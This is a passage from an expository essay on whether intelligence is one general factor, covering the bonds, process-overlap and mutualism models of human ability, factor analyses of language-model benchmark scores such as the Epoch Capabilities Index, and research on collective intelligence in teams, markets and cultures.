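In one version of the dice model, each person is one throw of 100 dice, and each test score is the total of some of those dice, picked at random. Test A adds up 64 dice, B adds up 36 and C adds up 25. The correlation between two tests is the number of dice they share, divided by the square root of the product of their sizes. A and B share about 23 dice, so they correlate at 23/48, or 0.48. A and C share about 16, which gives 0.40, and B and C share about 9, which gives 0.30. Spearman's method then gives a general factor with loadings of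 0.8, 0.6 and 0.5. This factor fits the correlations perfectly, although the dice are independent and no single die matters much. The loadings reflect only how many dice each test uses.

Thomson repeated the argument for decades. *A gaggle of g's* describes the exchange as "a fusillade" from his side rather than a debate. *A New Lease of Life for Thomson's Bonds Model of Intelligence* (Bartholomew, Deary and Lawn, 2009) revived the model and found no statistical way to distinguish it from Spearman's.

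Van der Maas, Dolan and colleagues, in *A Dynamical Model of General Intelligence* (2006), list three findings that Jensen and the psychologist Hans Eysenck raised against the simple version. Some very narrow tests load highly on the general factor, although they should use few bonds. Repeating digits forwards and repeating them backwards seem similar but correlate only modestly, while some tests that seem unrelated correlate strongly. And brain damage sometimes destroys one ability and spares the rest, which is odd if every ability draws on the same pool.

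### Process overlap

Kovacs and Conway kept Thomson's idea of overlap but specified what overlaps. In their theory, a test item requires both processes specific to its subject matter, such as verbal or spatial ones, and executive processes, which keep a goal in mind and suppress distractions. Nearly every test requires executive processes, so all tests correlate. Tests of the same subject also share the more specific processes, so they form clusters (Burgoyne et al., 2022).

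Strength in one process can make up for weakness in another within the same domain, but not across domains, because the chance of a correct answer is the product of the chances of coping with each domain's demands. If someone has a 90% chance of managing the verbal part of an item and a 50% chance of managing the executive part, the chance of success is 45%. Executive processes act as a bottleneck, because perfect verbal ability would raise the chance of success only to 50%, while a 90% chance of managing the executive part would raise it to 81%.

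The theory fits the finding that scores on working memory tests, which rely heavily on executive processes, correlate with IQ at up to 0.80, while scores on very simple tasks rarely correlate with it above 0.30. It also implies that *g* is stronger in populations with weaker executive processes, because more of their errors have the same source. Van der Maas and colleagues had reviewed studies of whether *g* is stronger in low-scoring groups and found that this pattern did not replicate consistently.

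Some supporters of *g* do not regard process overlap theory as a rival. The reply *A g Theorist on Why Kovacs and Conway's Process Overlap Theory Amplifies* (2016) presents it as an addition to *g* theory. This view is understandable, because a few processes that limit performance on almost every test resemble a general ability. But Kovacs and Conway describe several independent processes, so two people can have the same score for different reasons.

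### Mutualism

In both overlap models, tests correlate because they draw on the same processes. Van der Maas and colleagues proposed instead that separate abilities come to correlate because they help one another grow. For instance, better short-term memory helps a child develop better strategies, which in turn use memory more efficiently. They compared the mind to a lake. If some lakes had better water quality, plants and fish than others, ecologists would not have to assume a hidden "lake factor", because the parts of a lake affect one another. Ecologists already had equations to describe such interactions.

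These are the Lotka–Volterra equations, which describe how populations of different species change when they compete with, eat or help one another. Van der Maas and colleagues replaced the species with abilities. The growth of ability *i* is

d*x*ᵢ/d*t* = *a*ᵢ*x*ᵢ(1 − *x*ᵢ/*K*ᵢ) + *a*ᵢ Σ *M*ᵢⱼ*x*ⱼ*x*ᵢ/*K*ᵢ, summed over every other ability *j*.

Here *x*ᵢ is the present level of ability *i*, and *a*ᵢ sets how fast it grows. *K*ᵢ is the limit the ability would reach without support from other abilities, which might depend on the brain tissue it uses. *M*ᵢⱼ is the strength of the support that ability *j* gives to ability *i*. Limits and growth rates differ between people, but *M*ᵢⱼ is the same for everyone. The first term alone produces an S-shaped curve that levels off at *K*ᵢ, and the second term raises the curve.

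Growth stops when the right-hand side is zero. Dividing by *a*ᵢ*x*ᵢ and multiplying by *K*ᵢ then gives *x*ᵢ = *K*ᵢ + Σ *M*ᵢⱼ*x*ⱼ, so each ability ends at its own limit plus the support it gets from the others. For all the abilities together, this is

*x* = (*I* − *M*)⁻¹*K*,

where *I* is the identity matrix, the matrix equivalent of the number 1. The growth rates and starting levels have dropped out.

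With two abilities that support each other equally, by an amount *m*, the solution is

*x*₁ = (*K*₁ + *mK*₂)/(1 − *m*²) and *x*₂ = (*K*₂ + *mK*₁)/(1 − *m*²).

If *m* = 0.3, the abilities of a person with limits of 10 and 6 grow to about 13.0 and 9.9, while those of a person with limits of 6 and 6 both grow to about 8.6. The two people have the same limit for the second ability, but the first person ends up better at it because their stronger first ability raises it more.

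If the two limits are uncorrelated across people and have the same variance, the variance of each grown ability is proportional to 1 + *m*² and the covariance between the two abilities is proportional to 2*m*. The correlation between the abilities is therefore 2*m*/(1 + *m*²). For *m* = 0.3, it is 0.6/1.09, or about 0.55.

When there are more abilities, weaker support between each pair can produce the same correlation. With sixteen abilities and a support of only 0.05 between every pair, the equation gives *x*ᵢ = (*K*ᵢ + 0.2*S*)/1.05, where *S* is the sum of that person's sixteen limits. Because every ability depends on *S*, any two of them correlate at about 0.51, compared with 0.10 if there were only two abilities with the same support. The model works only if the support is weak enough for growth to stop. At a support of 0.07, the sixteen abilities would grow without end, because a one-unit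 rise in all of them would add 1.05 units of support to each.

Van der Maas and colleagues also simulated 1,000 people with these sixteen abilities. In a second simulation, they removed the mutual support and gave each person limits that correlated at 0.5, as a common cause would produce. Both simulations gave correlations near 0.5, and a single general factor fitted both well. The result also held when about 5% of the interactions were harmful. When they made support strong within four groups of abilities and weak between them, they got four group factors with a general factor above them, much as in real test data.

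*S* differs from *g* in that it is a total, with no influence apart from its parts. A high total may come from exceptional memory in one person and exceptional language in another. A high loading is also hard to interpret, because the ability may be one that helps many others or one that many others help. If working memory is the second kind, training it would do little for other abilities.

### Evidence that could separate the models

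Testing people once can't distinguish these explanations, but testing the same people repeatedly might. In 2017 Rogier Kievit and colleagues studied vocabulary and reasoning in 785 people aged 14 to 25, most of whom took the tests twice, about a year and a half apart. Those who started with larger vocabularies improved more in reasoning, and those who started with better reasoning improved more in vocabulary. Mutualism predicts this pattern, and the mutualism model fitted the data better than one in which changes in a single *g* drove both abilities. This is the most direct evidence for mutualism, but it is observational, so good schooling or an interest in books could have helped both abilities without either helping the other.

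A study of how *g* changes with age was less favourable. If *g* comes from interaction, it should be weak in infancy, because the abilities have not yet had time to affect one another. *Dynamic mutualism versus g factor theory* (2013) measured the strength of *g* in 5,200 people aged 2.5 to 90. *g* strengthened only slightly up to about age ten, and much or all of that rise may have come from differences in the number of tests each age group took. The paper concludes that the data fail to confirm mutualism. However, when van der Maas and colleagues raised the support to 0.065 in their simulation, the correlations reached full strength before average ability had begun to rise much. *g* may therefore strengthen before age 2.5, too early for the 2013 study to detect. Van der Maas and colleagues also cite a study of infants aged 7 and 12 months that found much weaker correlations than in older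 children.

Mutualism can also explain why test scores in the first three years of life hardly predict scores at 18. Early scores depend on starting levels and growth rates, neither of which affects the final level. But predictions improved with age in the same way in the simulation with a common cause, so this finding doesn't favour either explanation.

Defenders of *g* as a real cause have a stronger argument from heredity. Jensen found that tests with higher *g* loadings tend to be more heritable, meaning that a larger share of the differences between people's scores goes with genetic differences. Mutualism can accommodate the heritability of IQ itself, which twin studies cited by van der Maas and colleagues put at between 0.5 and 0.8, because separate genes could affect separate limits. It also helps to explain why heritability rises with age, since the limits matter more as growth slows.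 But to reproduce Jensen's finding, van der Maas and colleagues had to let the genetic influences on different limits correlate slightly, at between 0.01 and 0.09. They admit that correlated limits undermine the idea of the model. The correlations are far too small to produce *g* by themselves, but they do bring back a weak common cause.

Another argument that *g* is one real thing is that different sets of tests measure almost the same *g*. Krakauer cites a study in which factors from independently designed batteries correlated above 0.95. But totals agree closely whenever they cover enough correlated abilities. If every pair of tests correlates at 0.51, as in the mutualism example, the totals of two separate batteries of twenty tests each will correlate at 0.95. The agreement shows that *g* is a stable summary, which both sides already accept.

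Krakauer, citing earlier research, calls *g* a strong predictor of job performance, education and health. Van der Maas and colleagues do not object to using it this way. But *g* can predict these outcomes without being a single thing inside a person, just as socio-economic status predicts health.

The brain should provide better evidence, because a single cause of *g* should be identifiable there. Candidates include the speed of mental operations and the condition of the brain's white matter, which carries signals between regions. Kovacs and Conway report that white matter explains only about 10% of the variation in *g*, and that *g* factors from different test batteries have different brain correlates even when they are statistically almost identical. Damage to one part of the brain can impair verbal ability but not spatial ability, and damage elsewhere can do the reverse. A defender of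 a single cause can reply that such damage affects only the specific abilities below *g*. Kovacs and Conway accept that this is possible but think it leaves little role for a general ability.

Van der Maas and colleagues write that the best refutation of their model would be a variable that correlated perfectly with *g*. Nobody has found one, but that is weaker evidence for the model than finding one would be against it. The researchers also think a full explanation may need all three mechanisms: a few especially important processes, overlap between tests, and mutual support between abilities. The evidence fits such a mixture better than it fits any one mechanism, and there is currently no good reason to insist on a single general cause.

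### One score from many interacting parts

The scalar and ecosystem descriptions can therefore both be true of the same mind. In the mutualism model, people differ along one main dimension because their abilities support one another. Finding a general factor does not refute the ecosystem model, and researchers who accept that model can still compute *g* and rank people by it. The same reasoning applies to human groups, in which Woolley and others found a single factor.

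The abilities in the model are parts of one person, not agents with goals. They develop together, and all the gains come from that development. A memory and a vocabulary that had each finished developing alone would not become stronger by being combined. The model therefore doesn't show that connecting fully developed specialists will make them generally capable.

The size of the general factor also does not measure how much abilities help one another. If everyone had identical limits, mutual support would raise everyone's abilities by the same amount, and there would be no differences for a factor to summarise. In the example with sixteen abilities, support raises the average ability to four times its unaided level whether or not people differ. To measure that benefit, a researcher would have to compare abilities that grew with support to those that grew without it.

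## Whether one score can summarise AI models

Psychologists found the general factor by giving the same tests to many people. Researchers can do the same with language models by treating each model as a person and each benchmark (a standard set of questions or tasks) as a test. The teams that have tried this since 2023 agree on the basic result that models that do well on one benchmark tend to do well on the others.

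### A general factor in benchmark scores

In 2024 David Ilić and Gilles Gignac published the largest of the early analyses. They started with 3,862 open models from a public leaderboard but kept only 591, because including near-copies of one model would have meant counting the same evidence many times. They found that a general factor accounted for about 66% of the variation in scores across twelve benchmarks, alongside a smaller factor for reading, writing and specialist knowledge. They had expected the benchmarks to divide into the broad abilities that psychologists distinguish in people, such as reasoning and quantitative knowledge, but no such division fitted the scores. Ilić and Gignac called the general factor achievement rather than intelligence, because it seemed to reflect acquired knowledge more than the ability to solve unfamiliar problems.

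Results for newer models are similar. Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh (2026), in *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities*, analysed 156 models on ten benchmarks and found that one factor accounted for 75% of the variation. Beaty, Deshpande and colleagues (2026), in *AGC-Bench*, gave 83 models creative tasks in six domains, including humour, storytelling and science, and found that one factor accounted for 81.5%. The main exception is an early study by Ryan Burnell and others, who found separate factors for comprehension, language modelling and reasoning. They had only 29 models, and their three factors fitted the scores poorly. The *ADELE technical blog* offers another reason for the conflict. Factor analysis needs tests that cover nearly all the relevant abilities, and AI may need a different range of tests than people do.

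These percentages are not directly comparable, because they depend on the method and the number of tests. Many of the analyses use the first principal component, the weighted total of the scores that captures as much of the variation as possible. If *k* tests all correlate with one another at *r*, the first component takes a share of

(1 + (*k* − 1)*r*)/*k*.

If every pair of tests has a correlation of 0.75, the first principal component explains 80% of the variance in five tests and about 76% in twenty. It would still explain 20% if the five tests were unrelated. Factor analysis excludes the variation specific to each test, so it gives 75% whether there are five correlated tests or twenty. A very high figure from a handful of benchmarks is therefore slightly less impressive than it looks.

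The highest figure comes from Krakauer, who collected published scores for 39 models from 2019 to 2025 on 14 benchmarks. More than half the cells in his table are empty, because developers stop reporting scores on old benchmarks and early models were never tested on newer ones. Nineteen models had scores on all five of his core benchmarks: MMLU (exam questions in many subjects), GSM8K (school arithmetic), MATH (competition problems), HumanEval (programming) and GPQA Diamond (postgraduate science). Across these models, the first component accounted for 90% of the variation in scores. It weighted the five benchmarks almost equally, so it is nearly the same as a model's average score once the benchmarks are put on a common scale.

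### Why models improve together

Models released later are usually better at everything, which isn't automatically true of people born later. A sample that spans several years will therefore show strong correlations even between unrelated skills. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, gives the same warning about its own data in *Benchmark scores are well correlated*.

Krakauer tested how much release date matters by fitting a straight line to each benchmark's scores over time. Release date accounted for between 47% (GSM8K) and 72% (GPQA Diamond) of the variation in scores. Models that beat the expected score for their date on one benchmark also tended to beat it on the others. With the trend removed, all ten correlations stayed positive and the first component still accounted for 77% of the variation, down from 90%, so release date explains only part of the general factor.

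Krakauer acknowledges two other confounds that release dates can't correct for. Developers train their models on overlapping collections of internet text, so scores may rise together because the collections grow, even if learning law doesn't help a model with chemistry. Developers also work before a release to improve scores on the benchmarks they know customers look at. If a laboratory tunes a model separately for five famous tests, all five scores will go up, and an analyst will find a general factor that comes from the laboratory's effort to attract customers.

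Model size is another common cause, and unlike most causes of human ability, it is often public. Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, a master's thesis at Oxford, argues that the general factor is largely a stand-in for size. Construct validity is whether a test measures the ability it is named after. Tests of the same ability should correlate more strongly with one another than with tests of different abilities. If a mathematics benchmark predicts results in history as well as it predicts those in other mathematics benchmarks, the scores are no evidence of a separate mathematical ability. By this standard, the evidence for separate abilities in language models is weak. Epoch AI found a median correlation of 0.79 between benchmarks in the same category and 0.68 between benchmarks in different ones.

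Kearns analysed results for 4,395 open models on 19 tasks from BIG-Bench Hard, a set of difficult problems such as detecting sarcasm and tracking shuffled objects. The average correlation between tasks was 0.64. It fell to 0.48 after he controlled for the number of parameters (the values a model learns in training). In a standard factor analysis, one dominant factor accounted for 72% of the shared variation, and model size accounted for almost half the differences between models on that factor.

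Kearns then built his own model, in which size influences several abilities and each ability raises scores along an S-shaped curve. Instead of one dominant factor, he found two of similar importance, which accounted for 41% and 36% of the shared variation, and a third that accounted for 14%. This change came mainly from the curve, although Kearns presents it as the removal of a proxy for size. When he used the curve without any information about size, he got almost the same split of 41%, 37% and 14%. The number of large factors thus depends partly on whether an analyst uses raw or transformed percentages. Kearns's factors may also correlate with one another, so a more general factor could still underlie them.

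His broader point still holds. Scores that track model size are useful for forecasting, but they may reflect how large developers made a model rather than an ability it has.

### Whether the general factor is weakening

Krakauer called his paper *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* because the first component seemed to shrink as developers adopted new methods. He dropped GPQA Diamond, which left 22 models with scores on the other four benchmarks, and divided the models by release date.

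| Period | Models | Average correlation | Share of first component |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2019 to February 2023 | 3 | 0.72 | 79% |
| March 2023 to March 2024 | 8 | 0.90 | 92% |
| April to September 2024 | 7 | 0.73 | 80% |
| From September 2024 | 4 | 0.43 | 64% |

He attributes the fall to specialisation. Until early 2024, the laboratories all built larger models and used more training data, so every skill improved together. Later, some laboratories adapted models to programming, and some built reasoning models, which work through many intermediate steps before they answer. He believes the last period shows a second dimension, which separates models that search deeply for a solution from models that recall a great deal.

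Krakauer warns that his samples are small and that the result for the last period is only descriptive. The usual check is to shuffle the scores on each benchmark, which destroys any real correlation, and see how large a first component arises by chance. He could not run this check on the last period, which has only four models and four benchmarks. For the seven models of the previous period, shuffled scores reached 64% about once in twenty tries. Random scores for four models give a first component of about 60% on average, so the 64% observed in the last period is almost no evidence of anything. None of the samples he could check supported a second component.

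On the five-benchmark set, the first component's share of the variance fell from 92% to 77% between the two middle periods, with seven models in each. Krakauer argues that general improvement over time can't explain this drop, because models within a period came out only months apart. However, the earlier period lasted thirteen months and the later one about six, so the earlier models had more time to diverge in overall ability. Estimates from seven models are also very uncertain. A share of 77% corresponds to an average correlation between benchmarks of about 0.71, and a single correlation of that size, measured on seven models, has a 95% confidence interval from roughly −0.1 to 0.95.

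Saturation could instead explain why Krakauer's figure fell from 92% to 64%. A benchmark saturates when the best models approach its maximum score, which narrows the differences between them. Suppose each score is the sum of one general ability and some test-specific noise with a standard deviation of 5 points. If general ability varies between models with a standard deviation of 15 points, any two tests correlate at 225/(225 + 25), or 0.90, and the first component of four tests accounts for 92.5% of the variance. If the models are clustered near the top and ability varies by only 5 points, the correlation drops to 25/(25 + 25), or 0.50, and the share to 62.5%. These invented figures nearly reproduce Krakauer's, even though every score in both cases depends on the same general ability. In practice the noise also shrinks near the maximum, which would weaken the effect.

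Krakauer himself notes that saturation makes a benchmark useless for factor analysis. His models' average score rose from 59% to 80% between the two middle periods, so saturation probably compressed some of the scores. Separating saturation from specialisation would require many recent models and tests on which even the best models score well below the maximum. The 75% that Haznitrama and colleagues found in 156 models suggests that one dimension still dominates after the arrival of reasoning models, but their sample is wide, which favours that result.

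Krakauer's other evidence for specialisation is weaker than it looks. He subtracted the first component from the scores and found that seven of the ten remaining correlations were negative, with an average of −0.24. He interprets these as trade-offs, in which a model gains programming skill but loses knowledge. But the subtraction forces most of the correlations to be negative. The first component weights the benchmarks almost equally, so removing it is nearly the same as subtracting each model's average score. Each model's remaining scores must then add up to about zero, so positive values on some benchmarks require negative values on others. With five equally variable benchmarks, the average correlation must be −1/4, almost exactly the figure he found. We would see the same figure even if learning to program never reduced a model's knowledge.

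Two pairs of benchmarks were exceptions. After the subtraction, MATH and GPQA Diamond still correlated at 0.59, and GSM8K and HumanEval at 0.53, both far above −0.25. The same pairs stood out when Krakauer removed the time trend instead, with correlations of 0.86 and 0.90, compared with 0.47 between GSM8K and GPQA Diamond. This is reasonable evidence for two clusters beneath the general factor, one for hard problems with many steps and one for routine execution.

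### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Benchmarks tend to saturate within one to three years, according to Epoch AI, so no single benchmark can show progress over a decade. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines many benchmarks, currently 41, into a longer scale. Epoch AI also publishes separate versions for software engineering and mathematics.

The method resembles the one examiners use to compare students who sat different papers. Each model has a capability *C*, and each benchmark has a difficulty *D* and a steepness *a*. The model's expected score on the benchmark is

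1/(1 + e^(−*a*(*C* − *D*))),

an S-shaped curve that passes 50% where capability equals difficulty. A computer searches for the values that best match all the known scores at once. As Epoch AI's *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* explains, a model counts as capable if it does well on difficult benchmarks, and a benchmark counts as difficult if capable models do badly on it. Two models need not have taken the same tests. If an old model took only an easy benchmark and a new one took only a hard benchmark, models that took both can link them.

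Epoch's page *GPT-6 Astra* (September 2026) put the OpenAI model at 167, compared with 150 for GPT-5 in August 2025 and about 126 for GPT-4 in March 2023. On a hypothetical benchmark with a difficulty of 150 and a steepness of 0.2, the formula gives GPT-5 a score of 50% and GPT-6 Astra about 97%. If its difficulty were 130 instead, both models would score above 98%, and the benchmark would hardly distinguish them.

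Near the top of a benchmark's curve, a large difference in capability produces a small difference in score, so a small error in the score produces a large error in estimated capability. Using a simplified version of the index, *A benchmark is a sensor* estimates one model's capability at 161.6 ± 0.75 from a middling score, whereas an imagined score of 95% gives 176 ± 4. The index therefore needs a continuing supply of harder benchmarks, or its values for the strongest models will become guesses. Linking old tests to new ones also requires models that have taken both. *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, a page of third-party notes, reports that Anthropic has an internal version with about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks, but that few results connect Anthropic's private tests with Epoch's public ones.

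The formula for the index determines the size of a point on its scale. *General capability and capabilities generally have no good y-axis* compares the index to IQ, where going from 115 to 130 is not necessarily the same increase in ability as going from 85 to 100. A graph of the index is therefore more reliable for ranking models than for showing that progress is speeding up.

### What the index leaves out

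Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* reports one large component in models' benchmark scores and a second that was "borderline significant", meaning that it was barely larger than components in random data. The second component is called "Claudiness" after Anthropic's Claude models. Models high on it tend to do relatively well on agentic tasks, in which a model carries out a series of actions with tools, and relatively poorly on vision and perhaps mathematics.

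A high score for "Claudiness" means that a model is worse at vision than its general level would predict, though it may still be good at vision. The method makes this second component independent of the first, so if doing well on any benchmark raises a model's score on the first, doing well must raise its score on the second for some benchmarks and lower it for others. Two models with the same index value can therefore differ in vision, and that difference matters to someone who wants a program to read X-rays, even if it accounts for a small share of the overall variation.

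The single scale fits less well when it includes people as well as models. Most people do almost perfectly on abstract visual puzzles such as ARC-AGI but are close to guessing on postgraduate science questions, while many models show the opposite pattern. No pair of values for *C* can reproduce both results, because the formula puts the more capable of the two ahead on every benchmark. *A four-axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* therefore replaces the one scale with four. The pattern can change as models improve. In July 2026 the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the puzzles, verified a score of 97.5% for Claude Opus 5 on their first version. But the single scale could not rank people and earlier models together, so it was already leaving something out when those models were the best available.

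### Starting from a profile

In October 2025, Dan Hendrycks and colleagues instead proposed a definition of AGI that starts from separate abilities. In Krakauer's summary, an AI must be at least as versatile and as skilled in its thinking as a well-educated adult. Their list of abilities comes from the Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory, the standard classification of human cognitive abilities, which has *g* at the top, broad abilities such as reasoning and acquired knowledge beneath it, and narrow skills at the bottom. They score a system in ten domains, each worth a tenth of the total.

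The ten-domain score is also a single number, but its weights come from a theory about people rather than from how models' scores vary. This matters most for abilities that every model lacks. If no model could remember on Friday what it had learned on Monday, all of them would score zero on a test of lasting memory. Because those scores would not vary, the test would contribute nothing to a factor analysis. The first component could then explain 95% of the variance in the remaining tests even though every model lacked an essential ability. The same failure would lower every model's ten-domain score by ten points.

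A total score still hides how a system does in each domain. A system with full marks in nine domains and none in the tenth gets 90%, and so does a system with 90% in each. The first has a gap that no educated adult has, so it fails the definition by a wide margin, while the second falls slightly short everywhere. Weighting the domains equally is also a choice, and Chilson and Schwitzgebel's objection to all such totals applies to it. The domains themselves come from studies of how people differ. Ilić and Gignac tried to sort benchmarks into abilities from the same theory and could not make it fit language models. The ten scores are best read as a list of human abilities that a machine may or may not have, without assuming that machine abilities divide the same way.

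### What a strong first component supports

A general factor is useful for prediction. Yangjun Ruan and others reduced the scores of 77 models on seven benchmarks to three components, the first of which accounted for about 80% of the variation. They used results from weaker models to predict how stronger ones would do on more complex tasks. Their predictions were more accurate than forecasts based on model size or training computation.

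Kearns ran a stricter test. He left out one of his 19 tasks at a time and estimated each model's capabilities from the other 18. He then used the results of the weakest 80% of models on the left-out task to predict those of the strongest 20%. The average squared error was 1.16 with his capability estimates, 1.47 with principal components and 3.56 with the number of parameters alone. The difference between the first two was not statistically significant, and about 70% of it came from a single task. Both methods predicted results much better than the number of parameters did, so benchmark scores contain information that the number of parameters does not.

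These forecasts are limited because Kearns's missing task always came from the same collection of puzzles as the others, and his method needed some models' results on that task before it could predict the other models' results. A high first component shows that scores on the tests in a set are correlated, but not whether they would correlate with scores on a test outside the set.

Haznitrama and colleagues gave ten models adapted versions of three tests that psychologists use to study particular mental functions. The combined result correlated at 0.86 with the models' average on standard benchmarks, as we would expect if there were a general factor. But the correlation was only 0.09 for visual matrix puzzles, in which the test-taker works out the missing picture in a grid. Ten models are too few to show that the two are unrelated, but the result is a reason not to assume that a high average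 on familiar benchmarks carries over to an untried task.

The factor is even weaker evidence about mechanism. One reasoning process used in every task would produce it, but so would larger models, shared training data, or engineers who worked on each benchmark separately. Abilities that support one another, as in the mutualism model of human development, could produce it too. An experiment could distinguish some of these explanations. If developers gave one of two identical models extra training in mathematics, and it also improved at law, that would be evidence of a real connection between the two skills. Comparing the scores of finished models cannot provide this evidence, however many models are compared. Stanford AIMS Lab's *AI Measurement Science* notes that average accuracy reveals little about why a model succeeds.

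A single score is most useful for choosing between models that are far apart, because the stronger one will probably be better at almost everything. Among the leading models, differences the score doesn't capture can determine which is best for a given task. In the creativity tests by Beaty and colleagues, one factor accounted for over 80% of the variation, yet the model Kimi K2.5 ranked first in problem solving and outside the top five in every other domain. Someone who needed inventive solutions and chose by the overall ranking would have picked a different model.

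## Intelligence in human groups and cultures

Psychologists usually test people one at a time, so the scores don't measure how much people achieve by working together. Evans and colleagues argue that human intelligence is already collective. If they are right, most definitions of AGI are wrong to compare a machine with one person. Their view draws on older research about teams, markets and cultures, and the research on each supports a different version of it.

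### Teams and markets

The anthropologist Edwin Hutchins studied the navigation team of a large US Navy ship for *Cognition in the Wild* (1995). Near land, two sailors on opposite sides of the ship measure the directions of landmarks through telescopic instruments. A third writes down these bearings, and a fourth, the plotter, draws each one as a line on a chart. The ship lies somewhere on each line, so two lines fix its position and a third line checks it. The team typically repeats the process every three minutes.

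Hutchins concluded that the people and instruments involved in navigating a ship together form a system that computes, with a memory and abilities unlike those of any member. This approach is known as distributed cognition. A sailor who reports that a lighthouse lies due east narrows the ship's position to one line but does not know where on that line the ship is. The chart contains measurements that nobody aboard made, and it lets the crew find the ship's position by drawing lines instead of doing trigonometry.

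In Hutchins's most striking example, the ship's gyrocompass failed as the ship entered harbour, and the crew had to add several numbers by hand for each bearing. They shared out the sums in one way after another and, after a few dozen bearings, settled into an efficient routine that nobody had planned. Hutchins argued that the team had found the solution before any of its members understood it. However, in open water, where a ship needs its position less often, one trained sailor can do the whole job. The team is therefore usually faster than an individual, but does work that an individual could also do.

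"The Use of Knowledge in Society" (1945), by the economist Friedrich Hayek, describes how markets allocate resources, a task beyond any individual. Suppose a tin mine closes and the price of tin rises. Manufacturers who can easily switch to another metal do so, and the others pay more. The remaining tin goes mostly to the users who would find it hardest to replace, although none of them needs to know who the others are or why tin has become scarce. A central planner would have to collect facts about every workshop, and many of those facts change daily and are known only to the people who work there.

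Hayek's market is a better example of a capacity that belongs to a whole, because no amount of training would let one trader replace it. But prices only help to allocate scarce goods, and they do that badly when production harms people outside the sale, as smoke from a factory can. Hayek's argument against central planning does not show that a market could do the other things its members can do.

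Evans and colleagues' example of a Sumerian scribe raises the same difficulty. The grain accounting system he worked in helped to run an economy, which he could not have done alone. But he could hold a conversation, raise a child and learn a new trade. The system was more capable than the scribe at one large task but much less general.

### Cumulative culture

Evans and colleagues have a stronger argument from history. They borrow the psychologist Michael Tomasello's idea of a "cultural ratchet", in which people copy one another closely enough to preserve improvements, so each generation starts where the last one stopped. Writing, law and bureaucracy then store some of the accumulated knowledge in institutions that outlast their members.

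In *The Secret of Our Success* (2015), the anthropologist Joseph Henrich collected cases of capable people who failed without inherited local knowledge. In 1861 the explorers Robert Burke and William Wills ran short of food in the Australian interior and ate nardoo, a fern that local people used as flour. Henrich blames their deaths partly on preparing the nardoo incorrectly, which left in an enzyme that destroys vitamin B1. The local people had inherited a safe way to prepare it, though they knew nothing about vitamins.

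Henrich had proposed a mathematical model of this process in 2004. In each generation, *N* learners copy the most skilled person. A typical copy falls short of the original by an amount *α*, but copies vary with a spread *β*, so a few are better. Average skill then changes in each generation by

−*α* + *β*(0.577 + ln *N*).

Skill therefore grows only if *N* is greater than e^(*α*/*β* − 0.577). If *α* is six times *β*, the threshold is about 227 people, and if *α* is seven times *β*, it is about 616. A population of 400 would keep improving at the first craft and gradually lose the second. Henrich used the model to explain why Tasmanians had fewer kinds of tools after rising seas cut them off from Australia. Krist Vaesen and others replied in 2016 that the archaeological evidence does not support a general link between population size and cultural complexity. The model also assumes that everyone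 can find the best practitioner and learn from them, which is easier in a village than in a country.

Even if Henrich is right, individuals may still have a general ability of their own. The argument for collective intelligence is weakest where it denies this, and apes raised among people provide a good test. In 1931 Winthrop and Luella Kellogg began raising a young chimpanzee, Gua, alongside their infant son. Over nine months she did better than the boy on some early tests, but she never learned to speak. The bonobo Kanzi, who grew up at a research centre surrounded by spoken English, did far better. In a study published in 1993, he correctly carried out about 72% of 660 unfamiliar spoken requests, compared with 66% for a two-year-old girl. But he did not go on to acquire adult language and school subjects, as children do. A rich culture raised his abilities without making them as general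 as a person's, so part of the difference must lie in the individual.

Culture and individual capacity probably multiply each other's effects. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an ape has a learning capacity of 2, a person has one of 10, and achievement is this capacity times the richness of the surrounding culture. In a culture of richness 50, the ape reaches 100 and the person reaches 500 because of their different capacities. In a culture of richness 5, the same person reaches only 50 because the culture is poorer. The 500 can't be divided into one part due to the person and another due to the culture, because it is the product of both.

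In a 2007 study, Esther Herrmann, Tomasello and others gave the same set of tests to 106 chimpanzees, 32 orangutans and 105 children aged two and a half. The children did no better than the chimpanzees on tasks about space, quantity and cause. On social tasks, such as learning a solution by watching someone, the children succeeded about 74% of the time and the apes about a third of the time. So people may owe much of their advantage to a talent for joining a culture. This fits the collective view well, but each child has the talent individually, and the ability to learn whatever other people know is useful for a very wide range of tasks.

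Evans and colleagues also write that primate intelligence increased with the size of social groups and not with the difficulty of the habitat. This is disputed. In a 2017 study of more than 140 primate species, Alex DeCasien and others found that diet predicted brain size better than social life did. Even if group life caused larger brains to evolve, those brains belong to individuals, so intelligence could still be a property of individuals.

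The view that human intelligence depends on culture can lead to opposite conclusions about machines. An essay in The Conversation from February 2026 argues that human intelligence is social, embodied and collective, so comparing AI with it is a "category error" and the idea that AI will surpass it is mostly hype. Evans and colleagues point out that language models learn from the written record of human culture, and expect intelligence to become far more powerful as a result. Relying on culture does not disqualify a machine from being intelligent, since people rely on it too.

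### A single score for a group

Some researchers have given groups the kind of test that psychologists give individuals. *Evidence for a Collective Intelligence Factor in the Performance of Human Groups* (Woolley et al., 2010) reports two such studies with 699 people. In the first, 40 groups of three spent up to five hours on tasks that included visual puzzles and brainstorming, and then played draughts against a computer. Each person also took an individual intelligence test.

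Groups that did well on one task tended to do well on the others, with an average correlation of 0.28. The first factor accounted for 43% of the variation in scores and the second for only 18%. Woolley and colleagues called the first factor *c*, by analogy with *g*. A group's *c* score correlated at 0.52 with its result at draughts. The correlation was 0.18 for the average intelligence of the group's members and 0.13 for the intelligence of its highest-scoring member.

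The second study, with 152 groups of two to five people, gave similar results. Its final task was an architectural design problem, which 63 other people attempted alone. Their intelligence scores predicted their performance, with a correlation of 0.33. When groups did the same task, the members' average intelligence score did not significantly predict the group's performance, but *c* did.

Across both studies, *c* correlated at only 0.15 with members' average intelligence. It correlated at 0.26 with social sensitivity, measured by having members judge emotions from photographs of eyes. Groups in which a few people did most of the talking scored lower. Scores rose with the proportion of women, largely because women did better on the eyes test. Group cohesion, motivation and satisfaction did not predict *c*. A later study, *Reading the Mind in the Eyes or Reading between the Lines?*, found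 that the eyes test predicted *c* equally well in groups that worked online, so the test probably measures more than the ability to read faces.

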